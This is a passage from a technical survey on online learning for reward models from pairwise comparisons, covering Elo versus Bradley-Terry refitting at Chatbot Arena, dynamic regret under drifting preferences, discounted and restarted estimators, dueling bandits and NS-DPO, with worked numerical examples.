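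Angelopoulos and colleagues also applied the idea to a reward model. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses rated by people. They then added a single number to all its scores and updated that number after each new rating. The average prediction converged to the average rating, and step size had little effect on the loss. This correction helps when the absolute score matters, but it doesn't change comparisons, which depend only on differences between scores.

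### Shrinking, averaging and uncertainty

If the true rewards are fixed, a shrinking step size avoids the noise that a constant step causes. In the one-feature example, setting η_t = 1/(ht) gives every answer so far roughly equal weight, and the variance falls to 1/(ht), the same as for refitting. But this schedule requires knowing the curvature h. A developer who assumes evenly matched responses would use η_t = 4/t. If the true gap is 3, these steps are too small, and about a sixth of an early error remains after 10,000 comparisons. A step size of 1/√t is safer because it shrinks slowly enough to remove old errors whatever the curvature.

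Averaging is another way to avoid having to know h. The developer keeps a constant step but uses the average of all the parameters so far. The fluctuations largely cancel, and the variance of the average again approaches 1/(ht). The small bias of about 0.12η remains, since all the parameters share it. The main theorem of Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti covers this method for Elo. After an initial period that the average leaves out, the mean squared error of the averaged ratings over t games is, with high probability, at most of order

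(exp(4M)/(nλ)) × (η + (log n)²/(λt))

With η of order (log n)²/(λt), this bound matches a known bound for refitting up to a factor of log n, and its dependence on M is better. So, based on the known bounds, averaged Elo loses little compared with refitting when the true ratings are fixed.

Both methods fail when the true values change, because they rely on an ever longer stretch of past comparisons. Cutler and colleagues propose shrinking the step size only down to the best constant value. Their schedule starts with a large step and, at the end of each phase, moves it halfway towards that value. In the drifting example, a constant step of 0.047 takes about 180 comparisons to reduce the squared error from 1 to its long-run level of 0.035. Starting with larger steps reduces the number of comparisons needed. Cutler and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that holds with high probability.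 This is useful because a developer usually sees a stream only once, and a bound on the expected error describes an average over many runs.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, also sets the step size, using an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. For one feature with z = 1, the filter keeps a variance P alongside θ and does the following for each comparison.

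1. Add the expected movement of the truth: P ← P + Q
2. Account for the information in the answer: P ← P/(1 + p(1 − p)P)
3. Take a step of size P: θ ← θ + P(y − p)

Q is the variance of the change in the true value from one comparison to the next. Starting from θ = 0 and P = 1, the first step size is 0.8. With Q = 0.0001 and a true gap of 1, the step size falls to about 0.1 after 50 comparisons and levels off at √(Q/h), or 0.023. This limit is the best constant step size when the true value moves at random, and once the step size reaches it in a steady stream, the filter becomes ordinary online gradient descent. With Q = 0, P keeps shrinking, and the version for many features is essentially the local-norm update from the previous section with a multiplier of 1.

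The next table compares the methods in the one-feature example. The second column gives the standard deviation after 10,000 comparisons with a fixed truth. The third gives how many more comparisons are needed to halve the error if the truth then jumps by a small amount.

| Method | Standard deviation | Comparisons to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, η = 0.1 | 0.22 | 35 |
| Constant, η = 0.01 | 0.07 | 350 |
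| Shrinking, η = 1/√t | 0.07 | 350 |
| Shrinking, η = 1/(ht) | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| Average of all parameters, η = 0.1 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| Filter, Q = 0.0001 | 0.11 | 160 |
| Refitting | 0.02 | 10,000 |

The two rows with 0.07 agree only because the shrinking step, 1/√t, equals 0.01 at t = 10,000. After a million comparisons, halving the error with the shrinking step would take about 3,500 more.

The filter is more useful when comparisons arrive unevenly. Mark Glickman's Glicko system for chess keeps a separate uncertainty for each player and increases it while the player is inactive. A newcomer's rating therefore moves more after each game than an established player's. The US Chess Federation gets a similar effect by lowering K as a player completes more games, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group LMSYS. For a reward model, the filter needs a d × d matrix. Its uncertainty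 also doesn't increase when predictions start to fail, because P depends on the predictions but not directly on how wrong they turn out to be. If Q is too small, the filter follows a sudden change as slowly as any other method with small steps. Such refinements don't always improve predictions. Király and Qian describe Elo's original update as a baseline for predicting sports results that is still hard to improve on after more than 50 years.

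All of these methods require the developer to choose η, Q or a schedule. The developer can run several step sizes side by side and weight them by their past losses, using the exponentiated gradient update from the earlier example of mixing known scorers. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on a different problem, predicting quantiles of the length of hospital stays. The mixture had about the same loss as the best single step size, and its own step size made little difference.

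### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using online Elo

Chatbot Arena began in May 2023 with a leaderboard based on Elo ratings, presented in its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). The website's code for online Elo, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024), sets K = 4, which corresponds to η = 0.023. This K is an eighth of the common chess value of 32, but it is still too large for the leaderboard.

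If a typical opponent is 100 points away, h is 0.23 and the memory is about 190 of a language model's own comparisons. The long-run standard deviation of a rating is √(η/2), or about 19 points. Refitting would reach the same precision with about 380 comparisons per model. GPT-4-Turbo had 7,007 by December 2023, enough for refitting to reach a standard deviation of about 4 points, so online Elo was in effect discarding most of the data. Five models on that month's leaderboard had ratings between 1102 and 1118. With 19 points of noise in each rating, online Elo would have ordered them largely by which votes came last.

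The order of the votes matters because a constant step size gives the latest votes the most weight. The blog by bryanyzhu mentions a Chatbot Arena demonstration in which processing the same votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially. Extra weight on recent games lets the ratings adapt when players' skill changes, but just adds noise when it doesn't.

LMSYS describes two fixes it tried before giving up on online Elo. It first looked for a K that kept the ratings stable and still let new models rise quickly. It then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and ran online Elo on each. This gave stable ratings, but LMSYS also used the spread across the runs for its confidence intervals, which made them too wide. Each run's ratings have a long-run variance of about η/2 however many votes there are, so the spread reflects the step size instead of the amount of data.

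In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS switched to refitting a Bradley-Terry model, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS says Elo's advantages in chess didn't apply because the website has the complete history of votes, so it doesn't need to update each player separately, and because most of the language models are fixed, so their performance shouldn't change. The new ratings were very close to the averages over the shuffled runs, and the ranking was almost the same. The main improvement was that confidence intervals are now wider for models with fewer votes.

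Refitting assumes that nothing changes over time, so LMSYS began to rate different versions of the same commercial model separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 1201 points and the June version 1152, which implies that the older one would win 57% of direct comparisons. LMSYS couldn't tell whether users really preferred the March version, because the users or their prompts might have changed and that version had never been compared with the models added after July. The team put it back online to collect direct comparisons. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, and a refit would then average the two versions without any warning.

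The developers of GenAI-Arena, a similar website for image and video models, made the same choice. In *GenAI Arena*, Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue that online Elo suits players with fewer than 100 games a year, while AI models on such websites collect thousands of votes of uncertain quality. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has kept the Bradley-Terry model. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil name it as the website's method and extend it to players made up of several subsystems. They also give an online, Elo-based version of the extension.

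A reward-model developer who stores all comparisons can refit to them, as LMSYS does, but often can't assume that the best parameter stays fixed, because people's preferences and the features' shortcomings can both move it. Refitting can adapt too if older comparisons count for less. If a comparison's weight falls by a factor of 2.7 for every m comparisons that follow it, a refit has about the same noise and lag as a constant step with memory m. The refit needs no step size, but choosing m poses the same trade-off.

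## What can be guaranteed when preferences drift?

An online method can stay close to a moving target if its total movement is not too large. For gradient descent, the guarantee is strong enough to be useful on streams of realistic length. For methods that also choose which responses people compare, the guarantees are much weaker, and most apply to settings simpler than a reward model trained on comparisons.

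### Measuring regret against a moving target

Dynamic regret compares the updates with a sequence of parameters u_1, …, u_T, one for each comparison:

Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) − Σ_t ℓ_t(u_t)

If every u_t equals the best fixed parameter, this is the prediction regret from before, also called static regret. As Orabona notes, a guarantee on dynamic regret is strictly stronger. The natural choice for u_t is the true parameter at comparison t.

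Two numbers describe how much the sequence changes. The path length P is the total distance it travels, Σ_t ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖. The number of change points, Γ, is the number of rounds in which it moves at all. A single jump from 2 to −2 has P = 4 and Γ = 1. A drift of 0.001 per comparison over 4,000 comparisons also has P = 4, but Γ = 4,000.

The sequence needs some such limit because otherwise u_t could be whichever parameter best fits the answer in round t. When two responses are equally good, the person's choice between them is random, but that sequence would still predict it every time, which no learner can do. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) warn in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* that minimising regret against round-by-round optima leads to overfitting.

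A reversal of preferences shows why low static regret is not enough. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two options, where the first always wins in the first half of the stream and always loses in the second. In a less extreme version for a reward model, a pair with z = 1 has a true gap of 2 for 5,000 comparisons and −2 for the next 5,000, so the first response's win rate drops from 88% to 12%. That response wins about half of the comparisons overall, so the best fixed parameter is about 0, with an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.365 for the true parameter.

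Suppose a developer refits after every answer and adds one imaginary win for each response to keep the early estimates moderate. The static regret is then only about 4, but the dynamic regret is about 3,280. The model ranks the pair wrongly for the whole second half because the old answers outweigh the new ones until the end. Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020), in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously*, describe this as a general tendency of methods that minimise static regret, which converge to the best fixed parameter.

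### Gradient descent against a moving target

The earlier proof for online gradient descent tracked the squared distance to a fixed u, and the distances cancelled in pairs. With a moving target, each move from u_{t−1} to u_t can increase the squared distance by up to 4B‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖, because all the parameters have norm at most B. Adding these increases to the old bound gives, for a start at zero,

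dynamic regret ≤ B²/(2η) + 2BP/η + 2ηL²T

Zhang, Lu and Zhou state the same bound with a larger first term, to cover any starting point. The new middle term favours larger steps. The best choice is

η = √(B² + 4BP) / (2L√T)

and the regret is then at most 2L√(T(B² + 4BP)). With the step size that is best for a fixed target, the bound grows in proportion to P instead of √P.

This best step size depends on P, which a developer doesn't know in advance. Zhang, Lu and Zhou solve the problem by running several copies of gradient descent in parallel:

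1. Choose about ½ log₂ T step sizes, each twice the previous one, and start one copy with each.
2. Predict with a weighted average of the copies' parameters. The initial weights favour small steps.
3. After the answer, multiply each copy's weight by exp(−α × its loss) and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Let each copy take its own gradient step.

Here α is a fixed number of order 1/√T. For any possible P, some step size in the list is within a factor of two of the best one, and learning the weights adds little to the regret. The resulting bound is of order √(T(1 + P)). Zhang, Lu and Zhou show that no method can improve on this order for convex losses in general.

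The next table applies the bounds to the reversal example, where B = 2, L = ½ and T = 10,000, and to a stream with ten evenly spaced reversals. The figures for refitting are estimates of the actual regret.

| Method | One reversal (P = 4) | Ten reversals (P = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | about 3,280 | about 3,260 |
| Gradient descent, best step for a fixed target | at most 1,000 | at most 8,200 |
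| Gradient descent, best step for the known P | at most 600 | at most 1,800 |
| Eight step sizes in parallel | at most 1,580 | at most 3,130 |

With one reversal, the parallel method has a worse guarantee than a single step size chosen for a fixed target. Its guarantee is better with ten reversals, but the bound of 3,130 is only slightly below the dynamic regret of 3,280 from always predicting 50%. These worst-case bounds hold for any sequence of answers, and the actual regret should be much lower.

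*On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2022) calls the extra running time of such parallel methods the main open problem in the area. For a linear reward model, the extra work is small. All copies use the same features, and eight vectors of 4,096 weights contain about 33,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a full curvature matrix. If each gradient took a lot of computation, a second version by Zhang, Lu and Zhou would reduce the work by computing one gradient at the averaged parameter and sending it to every copy.

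### Faster rates from curvature

The noise and lag calculation in the previous section suggests a better rate than √(TP). With the best step size for steady drift, the average excess loss was proportional to the ⅔ power of the drift per comparison. The drift per comparison is P/T, so the total excess loss is of order T^(1/3)P^(2/3).

*Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) proves this rate for the logistic loss without assuming random answers or steady drift. Its method averages predictions over a distribution of parameters, like the method of Foster and colleagues, but after each answer it also mixes in a fraction 1/T of the starting distribution. This leaves every region of parameters enough probability to recover quickly when preferences reverse, even a region that has predicted badly for 5,000 comparisons and would otherwise have almost none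 left. The method doesn't need P as an input, and its regret is of order d T^(1/3)P^(2/3) log T.

As before, the averaging takes a lot of computation, and its predictions may not match those of any single reward parameter. An earlier method by Dheeraj Baby and colleagues uses one parameter at a time, but its bound grows with d^(10/3). At d = 4,096, that factor alone is about a trillion. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama add that, even with P known, it was unclear how to choose a step size that achieves the faster rate in general, for either gradient descent or the Newton step.

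### Discounted mirror descent

The local-norm update adapts its step size to each direction, but its curvature matrix only grows, so its steps keep shrinking and it follows a late change about as slowly as refitting does. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) gives older observations less weight in this matrix. Its learner picks single actions and observes a direct reward for each, such as a click, so z in the formulas below stands for the features of one action.

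Before each update, the algorithm ages the accumulated curvature by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

A_t = γC_t + (1 − γ)λI

It then takes the second-order step of the undiscounted algorithm with A_t in place of C_t:

θ_{t+1} = the allowed θ that minimises g_t·θ + ½(θ − θ_t)ᵀ(H_t + A_t/η)(θ − θ_t)

where g_t and H_t are the gradient and Hessian of the newest loss at θ_t. Finally it adds the newest curvature, measured at θ_{t+1}, to A_t. Written out in full, the matrix is

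C_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} γ^(t−1−s) σ′(z_s·θ_{s+1}) z_s z_sᵀ

The term (1 − γ)λI restores the part of λI lost to discounting, so the matrix stays invertible. The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective memory: 100 observations when γ = 0.99.

In the earlier example, 990 evenly matched comparisons gave the first weight a total curvature of 247.5. With γ = 0.99, the total can never exceed 25, apart from λ. A surprise of 0.5 then moves the weight by about 0.02 instead of 0.002, however long the stream has run. If no observation involves that feature for the next 300 rounds, the curvature falls from 25 to 1.2, and the same surprise moves the weight by about 0.34. The larger step helps if preferences have changed. If they haven't, a single noisy answer spoils a good estimate, because the discount depends only on elapsed time, not on any sign of change.

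The proof for the undiscounted update no longer works. It relied on the fact that a gambler's money is unlikely ever to grow large in a fair game. Discounting the logarithm of the money by γ turns an amount M into M^γ before each bet. With γ = 0.99, a gambler with 0.5 units left starts the next round with 0.503, so the game gives money to gamblers who have lost and is no longer fair.

Lee and Oh instead look at the gambler's money at one fixed round t. Each bet then has a weight between 0 and 1, used as an exponent. Raising a positive random quantity with average 1 to such a power cannot push its average above 1, so the final amount is still unlikely to be large. To cover all rounds, they let the permitted failure probability at round t shrink like 1/t². With an overall failure probability of 1%, the bound on the logarithm is 23.5 at t = 10,000, compared with 4.6 for the earlier bound.

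The other reason is that the answer in round s came from the true parameter of round s, while the error bound has to hold for the current parameter. Lee and Oh bound the resulting difference in loss separately, which adds a drift term to the radius of the confidence set. Just after a jump of size 1, this term is proportional to 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.99. It then decays at half the rate of the weight of the old answers. The learner can't compute the term without knowing the drift, so the algorithm leaves it out when choosing actions.

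### What the discounted update guarantees

The guarantee is for dynamic decision regret, here the total difference in expected reward between the best action in each round and the chosen one. For drift with path length P, and leaving out logarithmic factors and lower-order terms, the bound is of order

√κ ( dT√(1 − γ) + P/(1 − γ)^(3/2) )

The first term is the cost of estimating from a limited memory, and the second is the cost of using outdated answers. They balance when 1 − γ is about √(P/(dT)), which gives

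√κ d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4)

If the parameter instead changes Γ times and stays fixed in between, each change costs at most about one memory length, and the best γ gives

κ^(1/3) d^(2/3) Γ^(1/3) T^(2/3)

Either way, choosing the best γ requires knowing P or Γ. For a language-model reward with d = 4,096, T = 30,000 and P = 4, d^(3/4)P^(1/4)T^(3/4) is about 1.7 million. Regret cannot exceed 30,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem provides no useful bound at that scale.

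Lee and Oh tested the algorithm on simulated data with five features, 30 actions per round and T = 5,000. The true parameter either made one full turn around a circle or flipped its sign halfway through. The algorithm's regret, averaged over 20 runs, was lower than that of every method they compared it with, including the undiscounted update and several methods that refit to discounted data or to the data since the last restart.

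These results are weaker evidence for the discounted matrix than they seem. Lee and Oh report using the λ and γ that the theory prescribes. For the circle of radius 1, the theorems give λ ≈ 69 and an effective memory of about 89 rounds. Each observation adds at most ¼ to the total curvature, so the data contribute at most about 22 in total, spread over five directions. The matrix therefore stays close to λI, and the update is almost ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size of about 0.03. In the undiscounted algorithm, the data would eventually outweigh λ, but the fixed memory prevents this here.

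### What a version for comparisons would need

Lee and Oh do not prove a theorem about comparisons, but the part of their proof that bounds the error in θ_t looks easy to transfer, because a comparison is also a yes-or-no observation whose probability depends on z·θ. Li and colleagues made the same substitution to adapt the undiscounted update. The features would need rescaling, and κ would grow because the gap between two rewards can be twice as large as a single reward. At BL = 5, the bound on κ would rise from about 150 to 22,000.

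The regret bound is harder to transfer to comparisons. Lee and Oh's learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus an allowance for uncertainty, then observes that action's reward. A learner with comparisons must pick two responses and observes only which is better, yet its regret depends on the rewards of both. A new proof would need a rule for choosing pairs that keeps collecting information about every relevant reward difference as older comparisons count for less.

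The theorem also assumes that the path of the true parameter is independent of the noise in the answers. This assumption could fail for a deployed language model if reading its responses changes what people like.

### Restarts and windows

Other methods forget by discarding data. A sliding window keeps only the latest w observations, and a restart method discards everything at regular intervals. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, analyse a window for linear rewards and prove a regret of order P^(1/3)T^(2/3), which matches their lower bound. If P is unknown, they divide the stream into epochs and use a second learning algorithm to choose each epoch's window length based on past results. This adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret.

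Later work found that this rate requires a geometric condition on the available actions. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without this condition, the known bounds for restarted and discounted estimates had been of order P^(1/4)T^(3/4) when the available actions change from round to round. Reward models face changing actions because every prompt comes with new responses. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) confirms that changing actions cause no extra difficulty for discounted estimates of linear rewards, but the rate is still the slower P^(1/4)T^(3/4).

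Hu and colleagues use restarts to reach a regret of order P^(1/3)T^(2/3) with changing actions. Within a block of n rounds, they treat the true parameter as fixed and the drift as a model error of at most L times the path length within the block. A learner that tolerates such errors has a regret of about √n plus n times the error. Summed over all blocks, this is about T/√n + nLP, which is smallest when n is of order (T/P)^(2/3). For T = 30,000 and P = 4, that is about 400 rounds, ignoring constants. Their result is for linear rewards observed directly, and choosing the block length requires knowing P.

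Among the methods Lee and Oh compare for rewards that pass through a logistic curve, MASTER has the best regret rate, of order κdP^(1/3)T^(2/3). This method, by Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo, restarts when it detects a change. Its guarantee covers only a fixed set of actions, and it did badly in Lee and Oh's experiments, where the set of actions changed.

The faster rate also matters less than it appears to. Going from P^(1/4)T^(3/4) to P^(1/3)T^(2/3) reduces the bound by a factor of (T/P)^(1/12), which is about 2 for T = 30,000 and P = 4. But MASTER's bound has a factor of κ, while the discounted update's bound has √κ. Ignoring d, MASTER's bound is therefore smaller only if T/P exceeds κ⁶. For single actions, κ⁶ is about 17,000 at BL = 1 and over 100 million at BL = 3.

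Storing a window of comparisons can take less memory than storing the discounted matrix. When T = 30,000, a window of T^(2/3) comparisons holds about 970. At 4,096 features each, these take up about 4 million numbers, a quarter of what the matrix needs. The matrix saves memory only when the window holds more comparisons than there are features. It still saves computation, because a window method has to refit to its data every round.

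### Drifting comparisons among a fixed set of options

Two papers prove dynamic regret bounds for actual comparisons, but without using features to describe the options. The learner repeatedly picks two of K options and sees which one wins. This setting fits choosing among, say, ten versions of a language model, but not a reward model that must score new responses.

In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) let two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. Each copy picks one option, gets a reward of 1 if its option wins, and gives successful options exponentially more weight. After each round, each copy also adds a small share of the total weight to every option to cope with change, much as Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama mix in their starting distribution.

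If the stream divides into S stretches, each with a single best option, the regret over T rounds with K options is of order √(SKT), up to logarithms. With ten options, five stretches and T = 30,000, this is about 1,200. Achieving this rate requires knowing S; otherwise the bound is S√(KT), or about 2,700. For gradual change, the regret is of order V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any win probability from one round to the next. Matching lower bounds show that the rates for a known amount of drift are optimal up to logarithms. The bounds don't require rewards to exist, so they hold even if people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

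Counting every change in preferences can overstate how hard the learning problem is. Kleine Buening and Saha describe three options where the first always wins 55% of its comparisons and the other two swap places every round. Over T rounds, the preferences change T − 1 times even though the best option stays the same. The regret bound for their algorithm, ANACONDA, depends only on how often the best option changes, and the algorithm doesn't require that number as an input.

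ANACONDA drops an option when another has beaten it by more than chance could explain. Since a dropped option might later become the best, the algorithm brings options back at random times for trials of varying length. When it has no good options left, it starts again. With K options, S stretches and T comparisons, its regret is at most of order K√(ST) log³ T. For ten options, five stretches and a leading constant of 1, this bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about a trillion comparisons.

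### Discounting a stored dataset

Developers who keep their comparisons can discount older ones directly. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logistic loss, but gets the rewards from how much more likely each response has become since training began. The paper's version, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's loss by γ raised to the power of the comparison's age.

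For a simplified language model with linear scores, the paper's theorem bounds the reward lost by the final model at order d√P n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The usual rate for fixed preferences is n^(−1/2), so for a given P, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The theorem also requires enough data at every time step and a known upper limit on P.

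The NS-DPO experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on datasets with 100 artificial time steps. In one dataset, the labels shifted gradually from US survey answers to those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

In another experiment, one automated judge labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the change came late and affected most labels. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels are current. With γ = 0.95, those labels have 64% of the total weight, which explains why NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy even when every label had flipped. When nothing changed, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

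In a third experiment, where the criterion switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change. A developer wouldn't normally know that date, so those results probably overstate the benefit.

### How fast do preferences actually change?

The choice of γ, window or step size depends on the real drift, but neither Lee and Oh nor Son and colleagues measure it for people judging AI responses; both simulate it. Son and colleagues mention new information, changes in who gives the answers and cultural trends as possible causes, but these could act over very different periods. The ratings of GPT-4's two versions on Chatbot Arena, discussed earlier, don't settle what the real drift is.

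A developer could measure drift by giving the same pairs to similar groups of people at different times. For evenly matched responses, with 800 answers at each of two dates, a change of five percentage points in the win rate equals two standard errors and corresponds to a change of about 0.2 in the reward gap. Dividing the change in the reward gap by the norm of z gives only a lower limit on the path length between the two dates, since preferences may also have moved back and forth or in directions that the repeated pairs don't cover.

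## What changes when the current reward model chooses the next comparison?

When the reward model chooses which responses people compare, its errors affect the data needed to correct them. If the model scores a good response too low, people may never be shown that response again, so they can't correct the score by preferring it.

Suppose the same prompt recurs with three possible responses, each with its own weight. A and B have a true reward of 0, and C has a true reward of 1. C loses its first three comparisons with A, which happens in about 2% of streams. A fit that adds one imaginary win for each side then puts C 1.39 below A, while B starts level with A. If the learner always shows the two responses with the highest estimated rewards, it compares only A and B from then on, and these comparisons give no information about C. Unless B also begins with a run of losses, the learner never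 shows C again, and every later round loses one unit of true reward. The prediction regret stays small throughout because the model correctly predicts that A and B are evenly matched.

Neither refitting the reward model nor collecting more data of the same kind helps here. Online gradient descent with a constant step size would eventually bring C back into the comparisons, but only because the ratings of A and B keep fluctuating.

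Most of the earlier guarantees still hold when the current reward model chooses the next comparison. The prediction-regret bounds apply to any sequence of pairs, and the one-pass update's confidence set remains valid because its proof requires only that each pair be fixed before the human answers. But the comparisons are no longer guaranteed to cover the directions that matter, so the learner has to use the confidence set to choose pairs.

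Theorists call this problem the contextual dueling bandit. In *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), a learner sees a context (here, a prompt), selects two options, and observes only which one wins. Regret is the learner's total loss compared with always choosing the best option. With a good method, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

### Three ways to get the pairs

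Li and colleagues combine their one-pass update with three settings and prove a theorem for each. The rates below leave out logarithms and constants.

| Setting | Who picks the prompt | Who picks the responses | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs come from outside | Environment | Environment | Reward lost after training: √d times a coverage term |
| Pairs are chosen to inform | Learner | Learner | Reward lost after training: d√(κ/T) |
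| Pairs must also serve a user | User | Learner | Decision regret over T rounds: d√(κT) |

When the pairs come from outside, the learner's only decision is which responses to deploy at the end. It chooses them pessimistically, as in the earlier example with four responses, by maximising the average estimated reward minus β times the uncertainty of the average features, where β is the radius of the confidence set. The reward lost is at most 2β√(ΦᵀC⁻¹Φ), where Φ is the average features of the best responses and C is the accumulated curvature. This bound shrinks like 1/√T if the comparisons cover every relevant direction at a steady rate, but it doesn't shrink if they never vary some feature of the best responses.

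The bound can be too loose when the uncertainty is computed from raw features. Suppose one feature has the value c for every response. It cancels in every comparison and has no effect on which response is best. But its weight can't be learned from comparisons, so with the β used in the proof, the bound can't fall below 4Bc. Subtracting the features of a fixed reference response before computing the uncertainty removes the problem.

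In the second setting, the learner picks the prompt and the two responses whose reward gap is most uncertain, which means the largest √(zᵀC⁻¹z). The worked step of the one-pass update ended with a matrix C⁻¹ that had 0.122 and 0.824 on its diagonal and −0.022 elsewhere. With that matrix, four candidate pairs have these uncertainties:

| z | Uncertainty of the gap |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.35 |
| (0, 1) | 0.91 |
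| (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| (1, −1) | 0.99 |

The learner picks (1, −1). The previous comparison measured the sum of the two weights, and this one measures their difference.

The rule doesn't account for how good the responses are, so people may have to compare two bad ones, which is acceptable when the annotators are paid. After T comparisons, the learner averages all its parameters and deploys the response with the highest average score for each prompt. The coverage term disappears from the bound because, for any prompt, the gap between the best response and the deployed one was never more uncertain than the gap the learner chose to measure. The theorem requires a search over all prompts and all pairs of responses, which is impossible for a language model, so a developer would have to search a limited pool.

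In the third setting, a user brings the prompt and reads both responses. The first response is the one with the highest estimated reward. The second maximises

estimated reward + β × (uncertainty of its gap to the first response)

A response can therefore appear second because it scores well or because the comparisons say little about how it relates to the first.

In the opening example, this rule eventually selects C again. Under the model, A has an 80% chance of beating C, so each of their three comparisons contributes a curvature of 0.16, for a total of 0.48. Ignoring λ, the uncertainty of the gap is 1/√0.48, or 1.44. With β = 2 for illustration, C scores −1.39 + 2.89 = 1.50 relative to A. If A and B remain level, B scores about 4/√n after n comparisons with A. This falls below 1.50 after eight comparisons, and the rule then selects C. If C wins most of its comparisons from then on, as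 it should, it soon becomes the first response.

### Why the regret grows like √T

The proof shows that a round can lose a lot of reward only if its comparison is informative. Let a be the first response shown, a′ the second, a* the best response, r̂ the estimated reward, and w β times the uncertainty of the reward gap between a and a′.

The confidence set guarantees that a true gap exceeds its estimate by at most β times its uncertainty. Apply this to a* and a. The second response has the highest sum of estimated reward and allowance, so a* cannot have a higher sum, and

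true gap between a* and a ≤ r̂(a′) − r̂(a) + w

The first response has the highest estimated reward, so r̂(a′) − r̂(a) is at most zero and the right-hand side is at most w. For the second response, add the gap between a and a′, which is at most r̂(a) − r̂(a′) + w. The estimates cancel, leaving 2w. The average reward lost in the round is therefore at most 1.5w. (The printed proof gives the allowance twice the weight that the algorithm gives it, but the argument here works for the algorithm as stated.)

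It remains to add up the uncertainties. With one feature and z = 1 in every round, the squared uncertainty after t comparisons is about κ/t in the worst case, and the sum of 1/t is about log T. With d features, the sum of the squared uncertainties is at most

2κd log(1 + 4TL²/(λκd))

The sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. The regret is therefore at most 1.5β√(2κdT log(…)). Up to logarithmic factors, β is of order √d, so this bound is of order d√(κT). Dividing the same sum by T gives the d√(κ/T) bound of the second setting.

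The factor √κ comes from assuming that every comparison falls on the flattest part of the logistic curve. In the third setting, this is probably too pessimistic late in the stream, because both responses should by then be close to the best one. That would put the gap between their rewards close to zero, where the curve's inverse slope is about 4 regardless of κ.

### How much data the theorems need

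For a reward model with 4,096 features and BL = 1, κ is at most about 9.5. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound d√(κ/T) falls below 1 only after about 160 million comparisons. No response can be more than 2 worse than the best in this setting, so the bound is uninformative for the first 40 million comparisons. Li and colleagues measured a κ of about 172 while training their reward models. With that value, the bound falls below 1 only after about 2.9 billion comparisons.

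The third setting is no better. After 30,000 rounds, d√(κT) is about 2.2 million, but no method can lose more than 60,000. With ten features, the expression is about 5,300, so the theorem could be useful for small problems.

The constants also affect which response the algorithm chooses. With the λ and β from the earlier calculation for B = L = 1 and d = 4,096, the allowance for a pair after 30,000 comparisons is at least about 13 times the norm of z, while the estimated reward gap is at most equal to that norm. The algorithm would therefore choose the second response whose features differ most from those of the first, however low its estimated reward. In their experiments, covered in a later section, Li and colleagues replace the uncertainty with a heuristic that takes less computation.

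### The methods that refit

Earlier methods for this problem fit θ to all past comparisons in every round. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) treats each pair as a single action with features z, as Li and colleagues do. Its Maximum-Informative-Pair rule shows random pairs for a set number of rounds and then fits θ by maximum likelihood. After that, it keeps only the responses that could still be the best and shows the two whose gap is most uncertain. The user therefore gets reasonable answers while the learner gets information. Aadirupa Saha's 2021 paper on contextual dueling bandits uses the same kind of estimate.

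According to Li and colleagues, the 2023 extension to reinforcement learning by Saha and colleagues has regret of order dκ√T. Li and colleagues' own bound is smaller by a factor of √κ. When pairs are chosen for how informative they are, they report the same rate that Nirjhar Das and colleagues obtained in 2024 by refitting.

One-pass updates save computation and storage compared with refitting. The smaller dependence on κ comes from the analysis, as it does for parameter error, so it is not evidence that one-pass updates make better decisions.

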